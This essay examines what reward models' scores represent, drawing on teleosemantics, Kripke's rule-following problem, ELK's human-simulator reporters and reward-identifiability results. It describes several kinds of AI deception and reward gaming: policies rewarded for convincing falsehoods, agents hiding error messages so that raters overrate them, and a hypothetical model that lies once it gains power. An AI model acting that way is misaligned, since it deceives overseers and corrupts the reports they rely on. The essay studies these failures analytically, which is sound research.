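AI assistants could raise this limit by teaching the operator new science, but a model that predicts how proteins fold may need far less computation than one that can also explain the folding to people. The predictor could therefore contain knowledge that people could acquire only with much more computation. Another proposal is to search directly for the model of the world that best predicts the videos and have people adopt it. That model might contain nothing corresponding to a diamond, in which case people who used it could no longer label whether the diamond was there.

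The remaining remedies keep the labels and add a penalty that should fall more heavily on the human simulator.

| Penalty on | Why it might favour the direct translator | Case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs only a dictionary between two models of the world, while the human simulator needs a whole model of human beliefs | The predictor is so large that the dictionary becomes more complex than the model of human beliefs |
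| Computing time | It reuses what the predictor has already worked out | Simulating human reasoning about the training scenes takes little time |
| Use of the predictor's later results | It can answer before the predictor has worked out the final video | The predictor works out what people will believe before it works out what happens |
| Working with many predictors | Its dictionary fits only one predictor | The predictor is simple to describe, so a human simulator can recognise it and give nonsense answers with any other |
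| Inconsistency across scenes | People may notice that a human simulator reports only the tampering they could detect | The human simulator finds a quick way to pass every consistency check that people can apply |

In the counterexample about later results, a thief who will steal the diamond only if the theft can go unnoticed tampers with the camera so that nobody can ever find out. The predictor can then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the theft will happen. A reporter that training has pushed to answer early can stop at that point and answer that the diamond is safe.

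Christiano and colleagues still see promise in several of these penalties and are particularly optimistic about combining consistency checks with the penalties on computing time and on the use of later results. They describe their own argument against consistency checks as far from conclusive. A later proposal, which received an honourable mention in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, uses pairs of scenes with identical video, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator must give the same answers about both scenes, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. This would count against a pure human simulator, but a reporter's answers could differ and still be wrong.

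### Errors that cost and errors that earn reward

The predator alarm keeps its function even though it is usually wrong, but in nature its false alarms harm the animal. With the figures used earlier, over twenty rustles the alarm prevents 100 units of harm and causes 19 through needless flight, so it persists despite its nineteen errors. By contrast, suppose a rater accepts twenty answers with equal confidence, one of them false. Each earns the same reward, so the false answer strengthens whatever produced it as much as any true answer does.

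The frog's detector also fires at small dark things that are not flies. A common reason for saying that its function is to detect flies is that only the flies fed the frog's ancestors. By the same test, ratings track plausibility rather than truth, because convincing answers earned reward whether they were true or false, while true answers that raters found unconvincing did not.

Biology also has cases of rewarded falsehood. A hoverfly's black and yellow stripes protect it because birds mistake it for a wasp. The hoverfly cannot sting, but its stripes are not a failure, because their function is to keep birds away. A policy that earns reward for convincing falsehoods is more like the hoverfly than like an animal that flees too often. An error that training rewards is therefore not a failure of the function that training creates. If it is a failure at all, it must be a failure of a function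 that comes from somewhere else.

What a score represents may depend on how someone uses it. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* discusses monkeys that run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm and look up when they hear an eagle alarm. On his account, the listeners' behaviour determines what a call represents, and a call is true when the response it prompts suits their survival. Developers use a reward model's scores in a similar way, responding to a high score by training the policy to produce more outputs like the one that earned it. If the developers prosper only when their system gives correct information, this response suits them when the output is true, and the high score for "east" is a failure even though raters approved of it. If they prosper by pleasing customers, the response suits them whenever the output pleases. Defenders of truth as the rated property would then need to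 show a history in which falsehoods harmed the developers, since good intentions alone would not be enough.

The argument from selection also leaves open what a model learns. In a LessWrong discussion of *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge (Burns, Ye et al)*, one contributor objects to the assumption that a policy will exploit every fault in its rewards. Rewards reinforce particular computations inside a network, and the contributor doubts that an honest policy requires perfect grading. A reward model is fitted more directly, but its training may also stop short of the lowest possible loss. A rule that tracks truth and treats the 50 mistakes as noise may be easier to learn than one that predicts them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) likewise treats it as a live hypothesis that language models represent whether sentences are true, because tracking truth is useful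 in so many contexts. The belief view is therefore stronger as a claim about what training rewards than as a claim about the mechanism the model learns.

### Raters who check sources or learn of their mistakes

A rater with an atlas no longer prefers the answer "east." Falsehoods of that kind stop earning a reward, and the reward model is penalized for scoring them highly, much as a frog loses out by snapping at shadows. A supporter of the belief view can reply that the reward model now rates what careful raters believe. The same reply applies to the better labels for the vault, since each improvement ruled out a simulator of one observer but left a simulator of a better-informed one. But where checking is reliable, careful belief and truth rank every pair in the same order, so convincing falsehoods no longer favor the belief view. The two views then disagree only about falsehoods that the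 check misses, such as a mistake in the atlas.

Labels that do not depend on anyone's opinion would provide a more secure link to truth. Whether a fly nourishes a frog, for example, does not depend on what the frog takes it to be. Christiano and colleagues accept that such labels would give the direct translator an advantage, if developers could obtain them for scenes that mislead human observers.

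If raters discover their mistakes later, the reward model doesn't change unless the corrections reach its training data. Suppose the developers in the example of 1,000 pairs find 40 of the 50 mistakes, correct those labels and fit the reward model again. The table gives the lowest average loss that each of three simple scorers can reach or approach if it gives one score to the answers it favours and a lower score to the rest.

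| The scorer ranks answers by | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.199 | 0.056 |
| Raters' first impressions | 0 | 0.168 |
| Raters' judgments after correction | 0.168 | 0 |

After the correction, truth fits the labels much better than first impressions do. The raters' corrected judgments fit better still, because they include the ten mistakes nobody found. Whether a reward model learns those ten mistakes depends on what they have in common. If they are scattered across unrelated subjects, the model has no pattern to learn, and truth may be the best rule it can learn. If all ten come from one unreliable source that the raters trusted, the model can learn to favour claims that source would support.

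Correction can also change the raters. People who keep discovering that a confident style has misled them may come to distrust it. But both kinds of correction require someone to discover the error. If a theft from the vault is perfectly hidden, no one corrects its label, so the reward model's score for it depends on how the model generalises from the thefts that people did discover.

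## The view that no single property is rated

On a third view, a reward model does not rate any single property. Those who say it rates truth and those who say it rates belief both assume that it does. Each time training raised the score for an answer like "Paris", the answer was true, it looked true, and the rater approved of it. On this view, nothing in that history makes one of these the rated property.

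The third view is stronger than the claim that a score mixes several considerations, because a blend of truth and plausibility could itself be the one property that a scorer rates. The philosophical arguments for this view are reasons to doubt that any fact determines a single rated property, blended or not.

### The disjunction problem

If a state represents whatever causes it, it can never be wrong. The nerve cell that fires at both edges and shadows, for example, would be right in both cases. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Joan, who mistakes a small fox for a cat. If her belief represented whatever caused it, it would mean "a cat or a small fox" and so be correct. Likewise, a reward model's high score would mean "true, or false but convincing", so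 giving a convincing falsehood a high score could never be an error.

Teleosemantic theories exclude the fox by appealing to function, but a history of selection can fit several functions at once. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, explains why this happens with the frog. Its ancestors survived because their detectors responded to small dark moving things, many of which were flies, and flies are food. The frog tracks small dark moving things in order to track flies, and flies in order to track food, so all three help explain its ancestors' success. The history does exclude airgun pellets, which frogs will snap at but which never fed them, and oxygen, which frogs needed whether or not the detector fired.

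A reward model's history has a similar structure. The model responds to wording that looks true because such wording helps it predict what raters will approve. Developers want outputs that raters approve, partly because they hope those outputs are true. Plausibility, approval and truth all help explain why the developers built the model and kept it. The raters' ability to read English does too, but it doesn't vary with the score.

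Suppose that 100 answers get high scores, and that all 100 look true, raters approve of 92, and 85 are true. If a high score means that an answer looks true, it is correct every time. If it means that the answer is true, it is correct only 85 times, but each correct score is more useful to a developer who wants accurate answers. Bergman reports that the philosopher Manolo Martínez found the same trade-off in the frog's detector, which is right most often if its signal means "small dark moving thing", although being right is most valuable if the signal means "food".

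### What the detector responds to and what its user needs

Karen Neander solves this by looking at the system that produces the signal. On her theory, a sensory system represents the feature it was selected to respond to. The frog's eyes and brain cannot detect nutritional value, so they cannot have been selected for detecting it. The signal therefore means that something small, dark and moving is present, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no perceptual error. Frogs can still misrepresent things. For example, a frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs.

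A reward model receives only the text of a prompt and an output. If Neander's theory extends to it, the rated property must be something the model can detect in text, so looking true is a better candidate than being true. Someone who thinks the ratings track truth can reply that the underlying language model has learned many facts from its training text, but where that text is wrong, the score would reflect the error.

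Neander offered her theory for perception, and extending it to reward models raises a difficulty that the original already faces. The frog's detector also responds to patterns of light on the retina, which nobody thinks it represents. Neander excludes them because the frog responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. Many critics think this reason fails. If they are right, the property a reward model rates could similarly turn out to be a feature such as length or the number of citations, rather than looking true.

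Ruth Millikan looks instead at the system that uses the signal, much as Papineau does with the monkeys' alarm calls. On her theory, the content of a signal is the condition that must hold for its user to succeed in the way its ancestors did. The frog's tongue gets it a meal only when the target is food, so the frog's signal means food and is false when the target is the pellet.

Millikan's approach makes the property a reward model rates depend on which outputs have served its developers well. Suppose a medical publisher and a companion app company use copies of the same reward model. The publisher drops any system that gives wrong doses, and the app company keeps any system its customers enjoy. The two copies rate different properties on Millikan's approach, but the same property on Neander's.

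| Approach | Rated property | A high score for "east" on the Reno question |
|---|---|---|
| Neander's, for either company | Looking true | Correct |
| Millikan's, for the medical publisher | Truth | Wrong |
| Millikan's, for the companion app | Customers' approval | Correct if customers like the answer |

The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a case that makes Millikan's answer look strange. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation lets some of them see red and enjoy it. These kimu climb a hill every morning to look at something red, and so they happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps them away from the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's brain state means "no snorf here", although a kimu might not recognise a snorf in front of it and would join a group of them around a red flag. Neander's theory gives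 the more natural answer, "red".

A reward model that responds to citations is much like the kimu. If true answers usually have more citations, scoring cited answers higher helps a developer who wants true answers, until the policy learns to put citations in false ones. On Millikan's theory, the score then misrepresents the false answers as true, while on Neander's it correctly represents them as having citations. Neander's theory predicts the score better, but Millikan's explains why the developer found the score useful.

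Millikan's approach can also make a signal's content too specific. Neander's example is a male hoverfly chasing a female. His chase succeeds in evolutionary terms only if the female is fertile and survives to lay eggs, so his signal would seem to represent those conditions too. Similarly, a reward model's score might mean that an output is true, relevant, inoffensive and likely to make a customer renew. Millikan replies that a signal can be only as specific as the information that reaches its producer, though Martínez disputes that this solves the problem. The reply would also weaken the case for truth as the rated property, because the score could represent truth only if the model could detect some sign of truth in the text beyond what makes an answer look true to raters.

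Each theory selects one property, and one of the theories may be correct, so the frog's history alone doesn't establish indeterminacy. But anyone who thinks the reward model rates a single property has to explain why one theory is right about what the score represents, when its rival identifies something equally real about the same model.

### Quus, grue and the rules that past ratings fit

Saul Kripke's argument, which he drew from Wittgenstein, allows far more candidates. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply it to language models. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57, and define a function called quus:

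x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

A speaker who is asked for 68 plus 57 answers 125. But all her earlier uses of the word "plus" also fit quus, a function that gives 5 for these two numbers. Kripke accepts that 68 + 57 is 125, but he asks what fact about her makes "plus" mean addition and not quus.

Nelson Goodman had earlier raised a related problem about prediction. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions give different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Goodman's problem is one of underdetermination, since it concerns which prediction the evidence supports, whereas Kripke argues for a form of indeterminacy, in which no fact settles which rule the speaker meant.

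A scorer can easily be built on the same pattern. Suppose raters never saw an output longer than 2,000 words. A scorer that rates outputs for truth up to that length and for approval beyond it has the same loss on their comparisons as one that always rates for truth. The cut-off could also be any greater length, so there are endless scorers of this kind. Theorems on reward identifiability concern which scorers still fit when the comparisons are unlimited.

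Anyone with access to a reward model can give it a 3,000-word output and see the score. This is an advantage over Kripke's case, because nobody can inspect what a person would say about every possible sum. But the score alone doesn't show whether a high rating for a long, convincing falsehood is a mistake about truth or a correct application of the rule with a cut-off. And if the rule is whatever the model does, the model can never be wrong, which is the disjunction problem again.

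### Arvan's argument against alignment

The philosopher Marcus Arvan uses similar reasoning to argue that alignment is "a fool's errand" in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), an opinion article for Scientific American. He compares two functions that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. All the data from before that date fit both functions equally well. Arvan concludes that no research can establish which one a model has learned until it is too late. He adds that giving the model better goals wouldn't help, since developers could not know how it had interpreted them.

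The date has now passed, but this doesn't refute Arvan, because any later date would work as well. The weakness is in the step from "equally consistent with the data" to "nobody can tell". Countless rules fit everything engineers have observed about steel, including a rule that all steel turns brittle next week. Engineers still build bridges, because a rule can fit the data and be very improbable. To reach his conclusion, Arvan would have to show that the function with the switch is likely enough to worry about.

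He does offer a reason to worry, which is that a capable system with bad goals would have a motive to hide them. That reason depends on claims about strategic behaviour, which researchers can test, and the number of possible functions adds nothing to it. He proposes to keep AI systems in line with police, military and social incentives, as societies do with people, but his own objection applies to this remedy too. A record of a system responding to incentives would also fit a system that will stop responding to them next January.

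### Simplicity, natural properties and built-in biases

The usual replies to Kripke and Goodman give reasons to prefer the ordinary rule. The most familiar is that it is simpler, since the rule with a cut-off at 2,000 words needs an extra clause. Goodman anticipated this reply, pointing out that in a language whose basic colour words were "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", the definition of "green" would need a date. The reply therefore needs a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on the choice of language.

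Neural networks may give a reason to favor some properties over others, because some functions result from far more parameter settings than others. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis make the claim in the title of a 2019 paper cited in *Scheming AIs* (2023): "Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions". If reward models share that bias, it counts heavily against arbitrary cut-offs. But showing that the score rates truth also requires showing that truth is simpler for the network to compute than plausibility, and it may well not be.

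In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) imagines a frog whose signal means "an insect before a certain date, or an airgun pellet after it". After that date, a researcher feeds the frog whenever it swallows a pellet, so catching pellets also keeps it alive. Bergman thinks a teleosemanticist may appeal to natural properties to exclude this meaning, by requiring a natural resemblance to past successes. He leaves "natural" unexplained, on the grounds that many other parts of philosophy also need to distinguish natural properties from unnatural ones.

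For reward models, the distinction would have to separate truth from close rivals such as approval. It is hard to see how it could, since approval is an ordinary psychological state and looks no less natural than truth. Martínez adds cases that no past success can cover, such as a speck that flies too fast for any frog to catch. A similar case for reward models is a proof too long for any rater to check. No comparison ever rewarded a correct score for such a proof, so past comparisons are little guide to what a correct score would be. Bergman is optimistic that teleosemantics can handle such cases, but he leaves the argument for another occasion.

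One reply is that a learner never treats all rules as equal, because its architecture and earlier training bias it towards some and away from others. Barman and colleagues grant that these biases help but doubt that they are enough. They report that language models added almost perfectly at the lengths they were trained on, then failed abruptly on longer numbers. Many of the six methods for improving this let the models add longer numbers, but none removed the abrupt failure.

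In another of their experiments, the models received an explicit rule for adding digit by digit and had to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those 90 came with correct steps, which shows that a model can give the right answer without carrying out the rule it was given. At 35 digits, Qwen3-32B got 39 right. The failures on long sums matter less here because they don't show that the models follow a rival rule. A person who loses her place in a long sum is still trying to add. None of the ten models in these tests was a reward model.

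The biases of reward models can also differ: models built on Gemma preferred "Love", while those built on Llama preferred "Freedom". Someone who claims that the ratings track truth would need to show that the biases favour truth on cases outside the training data, whichever language model the developers start from. Even this would only make the scores predictable, and would not explain why following the bias is correct and departing from it is an error.

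Kripke's answer is that a community's practice of correction determines which uses are correct. Barman and colleagues point out that a benchmark is a fixed record of past judgments, whereas a speaker is accountable to people who can still object. A reward model whose developers keep reviewing and correcting its scores is more like the speaker. A written standard would not replace this practice, because someone would have to interpret it too.

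### Indeterminacy without arbitrariness

Teleosemantics also has its own reply to Kripke, which Millikan developed against Fodor. The rule for a signal must help explain why its past uses succeeded, not merely fit them. Only a few candidate rules for the frog's signal meet this requirement, and Bergman argues that theorists should accept all of them.

Bergman's argument starts from a disagreement among theorists, both about how to give the frog's signal a unique content and about which content a correct theory should give it. Some want the content to explain what the frog does, which favours food, while others want it to reflect what the frog can tell apart, which favours small dark moving things. No one, however, proposes an arbitrary content such as helicopters. Bergman thinks the best explanation is that the signal has several contents and each theorist has noticed one of them, so a complete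 description of the signal has to list them all.

Disagreement among theorists does not prove the view, since they also disagree about hard questions that have one answer. Bergman originally also supported the view by comparing the frog's signal to vague words such as "bald", which are useful even though no exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest. He made that comparison in 2021, but by 2024 he had concluded that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon. The case now depends more on whether content can serve its purpose when a signal has several contents, and especially on whether error is still possible.

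Bergman thinks it does, because each content sets its own standard. A reward model's high score could meet some of these standards and fail others.

| Output with a high score | By the standard of truth | By the standard of plausibility | By the standard of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris", stated politely | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| "Paris", with an insult | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
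| "East", for Reno | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| "Oslo", for the capital of France | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

A high score for "Oslo" is an error by every standard on the list. The score for "east" is wrong in one respect and right in two. One objection is that nothing is true in only some respects, so a representation cannot be partly correct. Bergman answers that correctness and truth may be different, but admits that he would then have to explain how people call sentences true. The objection is weaker for reward models, because a score is a number and not a sentence. "East" is false whatever the score represents, and only the score can be correct in some respects and not in others.

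When the candidate properties agree about an output, the indeterminacy does not affect whether its score is correct. It can still matter to a developer, because the candidates lead to different predictions about untried outputs, and training a policy for high scores tends to find the outputs on which they disagree. Bergman's view does not determine whether to change the score of such an output, which depends on what the developer wants.

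The best reply to Bergman uses his own argument that human beliefs have determinate contents because people can reach a belief by many routes and use it for many purposes. Learning also narrows the possible contents. Suppose a frog learned to ignore specks that follow the pop of an airgun. If its signal meant "small dark moving thing", the frog would have learned to miss things it should report. It makes more sense to say that the signal meant flies or food all along and that the frog got better at finding them.

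A reward model whose developers keep correcting it against checked facts resembles this frog, and the corrections are a reason to think its ratings track truth rather than plausibility. Bergman concedes that the argument is not conclusive, because the content might instead change as the frog learns. The argument does not apply to a frozen reward model. Such a model combines many cues, as a person with beliefs does, but its score normally has only one use, rewarding outputs, so it is closer to the ordinary frog than to a person with beliefs.

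All these arguments consider only properties that people have words for. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that what a model's states represent may match no human concept. A score could then track one definite property that has no name, perhaps one shared by most true answers, many convincing ones, and some outputs that no rater would think to group with them. The frog's case may be similar, since "fly" and "food" are human categories.

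To support this suggestion, researchers would need to describe the property in a way that predicts scores on new outputs better than truth, plausibility or approval does. The description would also have to be independent of the scores. "Whatever this model scores highly" would fit perfectly, but it would make every score correct, just as Joan could never mistake a small fox for a cat if her belief meant "a cat or a small fox".

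## What comparison data can settle

A reward function is identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. A developer with a hundred comparisons may not know how heavily raters weigh truth, and ten thousand more would help. But no number of pairs like Paris and Oslo can separate the truth scorer from the plausibility scorer. Even carefully chosen pairs leave some ambiguities, since raters who want different things can make the same choices.

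### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a data source as a function that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce in unlimited quantity. Reward functions that yield the same data form a group, and a learner can find the right group but has no evidence for choosing within it. Skalse and colleagues describe each group by the changes that turn one member into another, and say that the data fix the reward "up to" those changes.

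A use of a reward can also be treated as a function, such as one that maps a reward to the policy that training would produce. The ambiguity left by comparison data is harmless for that use if every reward function that fits the data gives the same policy.

Adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes neither the fit nor the policy. In the idealised solution, adding 100 to the scores of both answers about Reno multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, e^(100β), which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

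The constant does matter when a developer combines several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the median or minimum of the models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own constant for the prompt. They prevented this by adding a small penalty to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

In tasks with many steps, a reward can also add a bonus for reaching some state and subtract it later. This changes the total reward of every complete path from the start by the same amount, so comparisons of complete paths cannot reveal the bonus, and the best policy doesn't depend on it. A more serious problem is that the comparisons don't constrain the reward for steps the agent could never reach in the training environment. The agent may be able to reach those steps if a developer uses the reward in a new environment.

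Noisy choices are more informative than perfectly consistent ones. Suppose three outputs have scores of 0, 1 and 2 on one reward function, and 0, 1 and 100 on another. A rater who never errs ranks them identically in both cases. But on the first function, tossing a coin between the best and worst outputs averages 1, the same as always giving the middle one, while on the second the coin toss averages 50 and the middle output still averages 1. With Bradley-Terry noise, the best output beats the middle one 73 percent of the time in the first case and almost always in the second, so the frequencies reveal the spacing. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the exact form of the noise, so the spacing of a reward model's scores is only as trustworthy as the assumption about how people err.

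### Weighing truth against plausibility

The two hand-written scorers make it possible to calculate what a richer set of comparisons would fix. Let the fitted score be a weighted sum, with weight a on the truth score and weight b on the plausibility score. Suppose that raters choose a true, plausible answer over a false, implausible one 88.1 percent of the time. The two answers differ by 2 on each score, so the fit requires

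σ(2a + 2b) = 0.881, which gives a + b = 1.

Any split of the total fits equally well. Now add discordant pairs like the one about Reno, and suppose that raters choose the true answer in 30 percent of them. Truth counts in favour of that answer and plausibility counts against it, so

σ(2a − 2b) = 0.30, which gives a − b = −0.42.

Solving the two equations gives a weight of about 0.29 for truth and 0.71 for plausibility.

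More discordant pairs give more precise estimates of these weights. If the total weight is already known, the 95 percent range for the truth weight is roughly 0.18 to 0.40 with 100 discordant pairs and about 0.28 to 0.30 with 10,000.

A developer without discordant pairs can still work out how much loss the ambiguity could cause. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, take all the rewards that fit the data, called the feasible set, and look for the decision whose worst possible loss over that set is smallest. In the example, the feasible set contains every split between truth and plausibility. On the question about France, "Paris" is the best answer under every split, so its worst loss is zero. On the Reno question, "east" loses 2 points if only truth counts, and "west" loses 2 points if only plausibility counts. Tossing a coin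 between them never loses more than 1 point on average, so it has the smallest worst loss. But a chatbot that did this would give the false answer to such questions half the time, so the method can't replace discordant pairs.

### Wanting truth and being fooled

The weights 0.29 and 0.71 summarise the raters' choices, but they aren't enough to determine what the raters want, because at least four kinds of rater would produce the same weights.

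| What the rater wants | What the rater gets wrong on discordant pairs |
|---|---|
| Truth with weight 0.29 and plausibility with weight 0.71 | Nothing |
| Only truth | Gives the true answer a 29 percent chance of being true |
| Only truth | Mistakes the false answer for the true one on a random 76 percent of occasions |
| Only what ordinary people would believe | Misjudges what they would believe on a random 24 percent of occasions |

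The second rater expects "west" to be worth 0.29 × 1 + 0.71 × (−1) = −0.42 and "east" to be worth 0.42. The difference of −0.85 gives "west" a 30 percent chance of being picked. The third rater recognizes the false answer as false 24 percent of the time, and then picks the true one with probability 0.881. The rest of the time she is fooled and picks the true one with probability 0.119. Overall, she also picks the true answer 30 percent of the time. If none of the raters misjudges pairs like Paris and Oslo, each of the four picks the true answer on those pairs 88.1 percent of the time.

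The difference matters for repairing a reward model. Better information would change the choices of the second and third raters but not those of the first, who already knows which answer is true.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of the problem. They describe a person by a reward, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation and tries to infer both the reward and the planner. Their first theorem is that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

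Preferring the simplest account does not reliably rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and show that three absurd accounts come close to the minimum. In the first, the person wants nothing and behaves as she does anyway. In the second, she wants exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake. In the third, she wants the opposite of what she does and always picks what she wants least. These accounts are close to the minimum because any account must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and a short program can construct each of the three from that behaviour.

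"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" shows that reversing both the reward and the planner (the way a person turns goals into choices) in a sensible account of someone's choices gives another account that fits those choices and is of similar length. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a rater who wants truth from one who wants falsehood but pursues it so badly that they make the same choices.

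These results hold only for programming languages in which certain basic operations are short, and there is no settled definition of a reasonable language. The claim that a sensible account must be longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting how much detail a sensible account needs, such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways what a person will pay for chocolate or for wine.

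The theory that a person wants to do exactly what she does resembles an extreme form of the approval view, since under it no rater is ever mistaken. Someone might defend that view as simpler than assuming that raters want the truth and then listing their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's result weakens this defence, because the theory that raters want nothing is about as simple.

They get around this by adding normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Some of these are very mild. Suppose developers give the four raters an accurate atlas and show them the Reno question again. The two who want only truth should now pick "west" 88 percent of the time, while the other two should answer as before. Inferring the raters' goals from this difference requires assuming that accurate information doesn't make people worse at getting what they want.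 Without that assumption, a theorist could say that a rater wanted plausible answers all along and the atlas confused her, though hardly anyone would. The theorem shows that we can't infer a goal from choices without a theory of the chooser, but it doesn't imply that all such theories are equally credible.

### Models of how raters choose

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the ambiguity that remains when the model of the chooser is correct from the errors that a wrong model introduces. They expect that neither can be fully eliminated, except perhaps in very narrow domains. A wrong model is more misleading, because a large dataset will produce a precise estimate even when that estimate is wrong.

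The usual model assumes that a rater adds up the rewards in each clip of behaviour she sees. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a case where this seems wrong. In one clip a car speeds towards a wall but has not yet hit it, and in the other a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip contains more reward, but most people would probably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far each clip departs from the best available decisions. They prove that unlimited choices made this way are enough to identify a reward function that yields the correct best policies, and that choices based on added-up reward can fail to do so. Their model also predicted people's choices better than the usual model in a simple driving-style grid game.

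For two complete answers to the same prompt, the two models make the same predictions if nothing random happens along the way. The dispute therefore matters little for ordinary chatbot comparisons, but more when raters judge part of a longer task, such as the first ten minutes of an agent's work on a program.

In that setting, goals and mistaken beliefs can sometimes be separated. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine a person watching a robot look for treasure on a grid. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, so she prefers a path to the left. They model each choice as depending on the reward along the path plus the value she expects from where the path ends. The expected value captures her mistake, so fitting the model still recovers her wish to reach the treasure quickly.

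The proof assumes that some reward function expresses the rater's preferences over complete futures, and that she compares unfinished paths by imagining, in a consistent way, how each would continue. Marklund and Van Roy's method works because the rater's mistake concerns what happens after the clip. A rater who thinks that Reno lies east of Los Angeles is mistaken about the output she is rating, so her error can't be modeled as a mistake about what happens later.

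### Raters who see part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who make mistakes because they can't see everything. The rater sees observations, such as a log file, forms beliefs about what happened, and chooses according to the value she expects. If she could see everything, an unlimited number of her noisy choices would determine the total value of each course of events up to a constant.

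When the rater sees only part of what happens, a reward model fitted in the standard way learns how good events look to her. In one example, an agent must install two pieces of software and can hide any error messages. When the log contains nothing about the second installation, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, the agent scores highest by hiding errors.

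Lang and colleagues prove that such training produces at least one of two faults whenever the policy it favours is not truly optimal and the truly optimal policy is not optimal by the training's standard. The first fault is deceptive inflation, in which the policy looks better to the rater than the truly optimal one would, and she overestimates it more. The second is overjustification, in which the policy performs worse in reality because it spends effort correcting her low opinion of it. For example, an agent might print long logs that the rater doesn't want because she would otherwise suspect that it had skipped the work. The theorem assumes that a given state of affairs always produces the same observation.

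Developers might try to correct for the limited view by estimating the rater's beliefs. This works for the second rater in the earlier table if they know that she gives "west" a 29 percent chance of being true. Her choices show a score difference of −0.85 between "west" and "east". Developers can divide this by −0.42, her probability for "west" minus her probability for "east", to find that she values a true answer 2 points above a false one. But if she gave each answer a 50 percent chance, she would choose at random however much she valued truth. Her comparisons on that question would not show how much she values truth, so developers would have to assume that she values it there as much as elsewhere.

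Lang and colleagues state exactly which changes in the values remain undetectable when the rater's beliefs are known. They are the changes that some reward function could produce and that average to zero under her beliefs for every observation she might make. Suppose a log shows a successful installation, and the rater thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the agent left error messages on and a 10 percent chance that it turned them off. If both outcomes are worth 6 points to her, the average is 6. The average is also 6 if leaving the messages on is worth 5 points and turning them off is worth 15. Her choices are the same in both cases, but in the second case an agent would learn to turn off error messages, even though the developers modelled her beliefs perfectly.

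In four small simulations of the two installation tasks, the standard fit never produced the best policy, while a fit that accounted for the rater's beliefs produced it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that ambiguity would remain there too. The simulated rater's beliefs were known exactly, which is never true of a person, but Lang and colleagues prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

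### Raters who use different criteria

So far each example has had one kind of rater. Real comparison data usually combine many people's choices, often made under different sets of instructions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's income or the criterion she was told to apply.

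A Bradley-Terry fit provably ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an output beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each output any score.

Suppose a user asks whether vitamin C cures colds. Raters see a blunt, accurate answer, a kind answer that slightly exaggerates the benefit, and a kind answer that promises a cure. Sixty percent of raters judge by truth and rank the answers in that order. The other 40 percent judge by kindness and rank the slight exaggeration first, the promised cure second and the blunt answer last.

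| Answer | Wins against blunt and accurate | Wins against slight exaggeration | Wins against promised cure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt and accurate | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Slight exaggeration | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Promised cure | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The accurate answer wins both of its contests, but the exaggeration gets the highest score because every rater prefers it to the promised cure. If the developers had left the promised cure out of the data, the accurate answer would have scored highest, so the order of the first two answers depends on whether raters also saw the third. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses this failure, in which the Borda count does not rank first an option that beats every other one head-to-head. It also notes that the comparison with voting is limited because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a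 language model can produce a vast range of outputs and changes as developers collect data.

More comparisons from the same mixture of raters would only make this ranking more certain. Recording which criterion each rater applied would help, because the criterion would then no longer be hidden.

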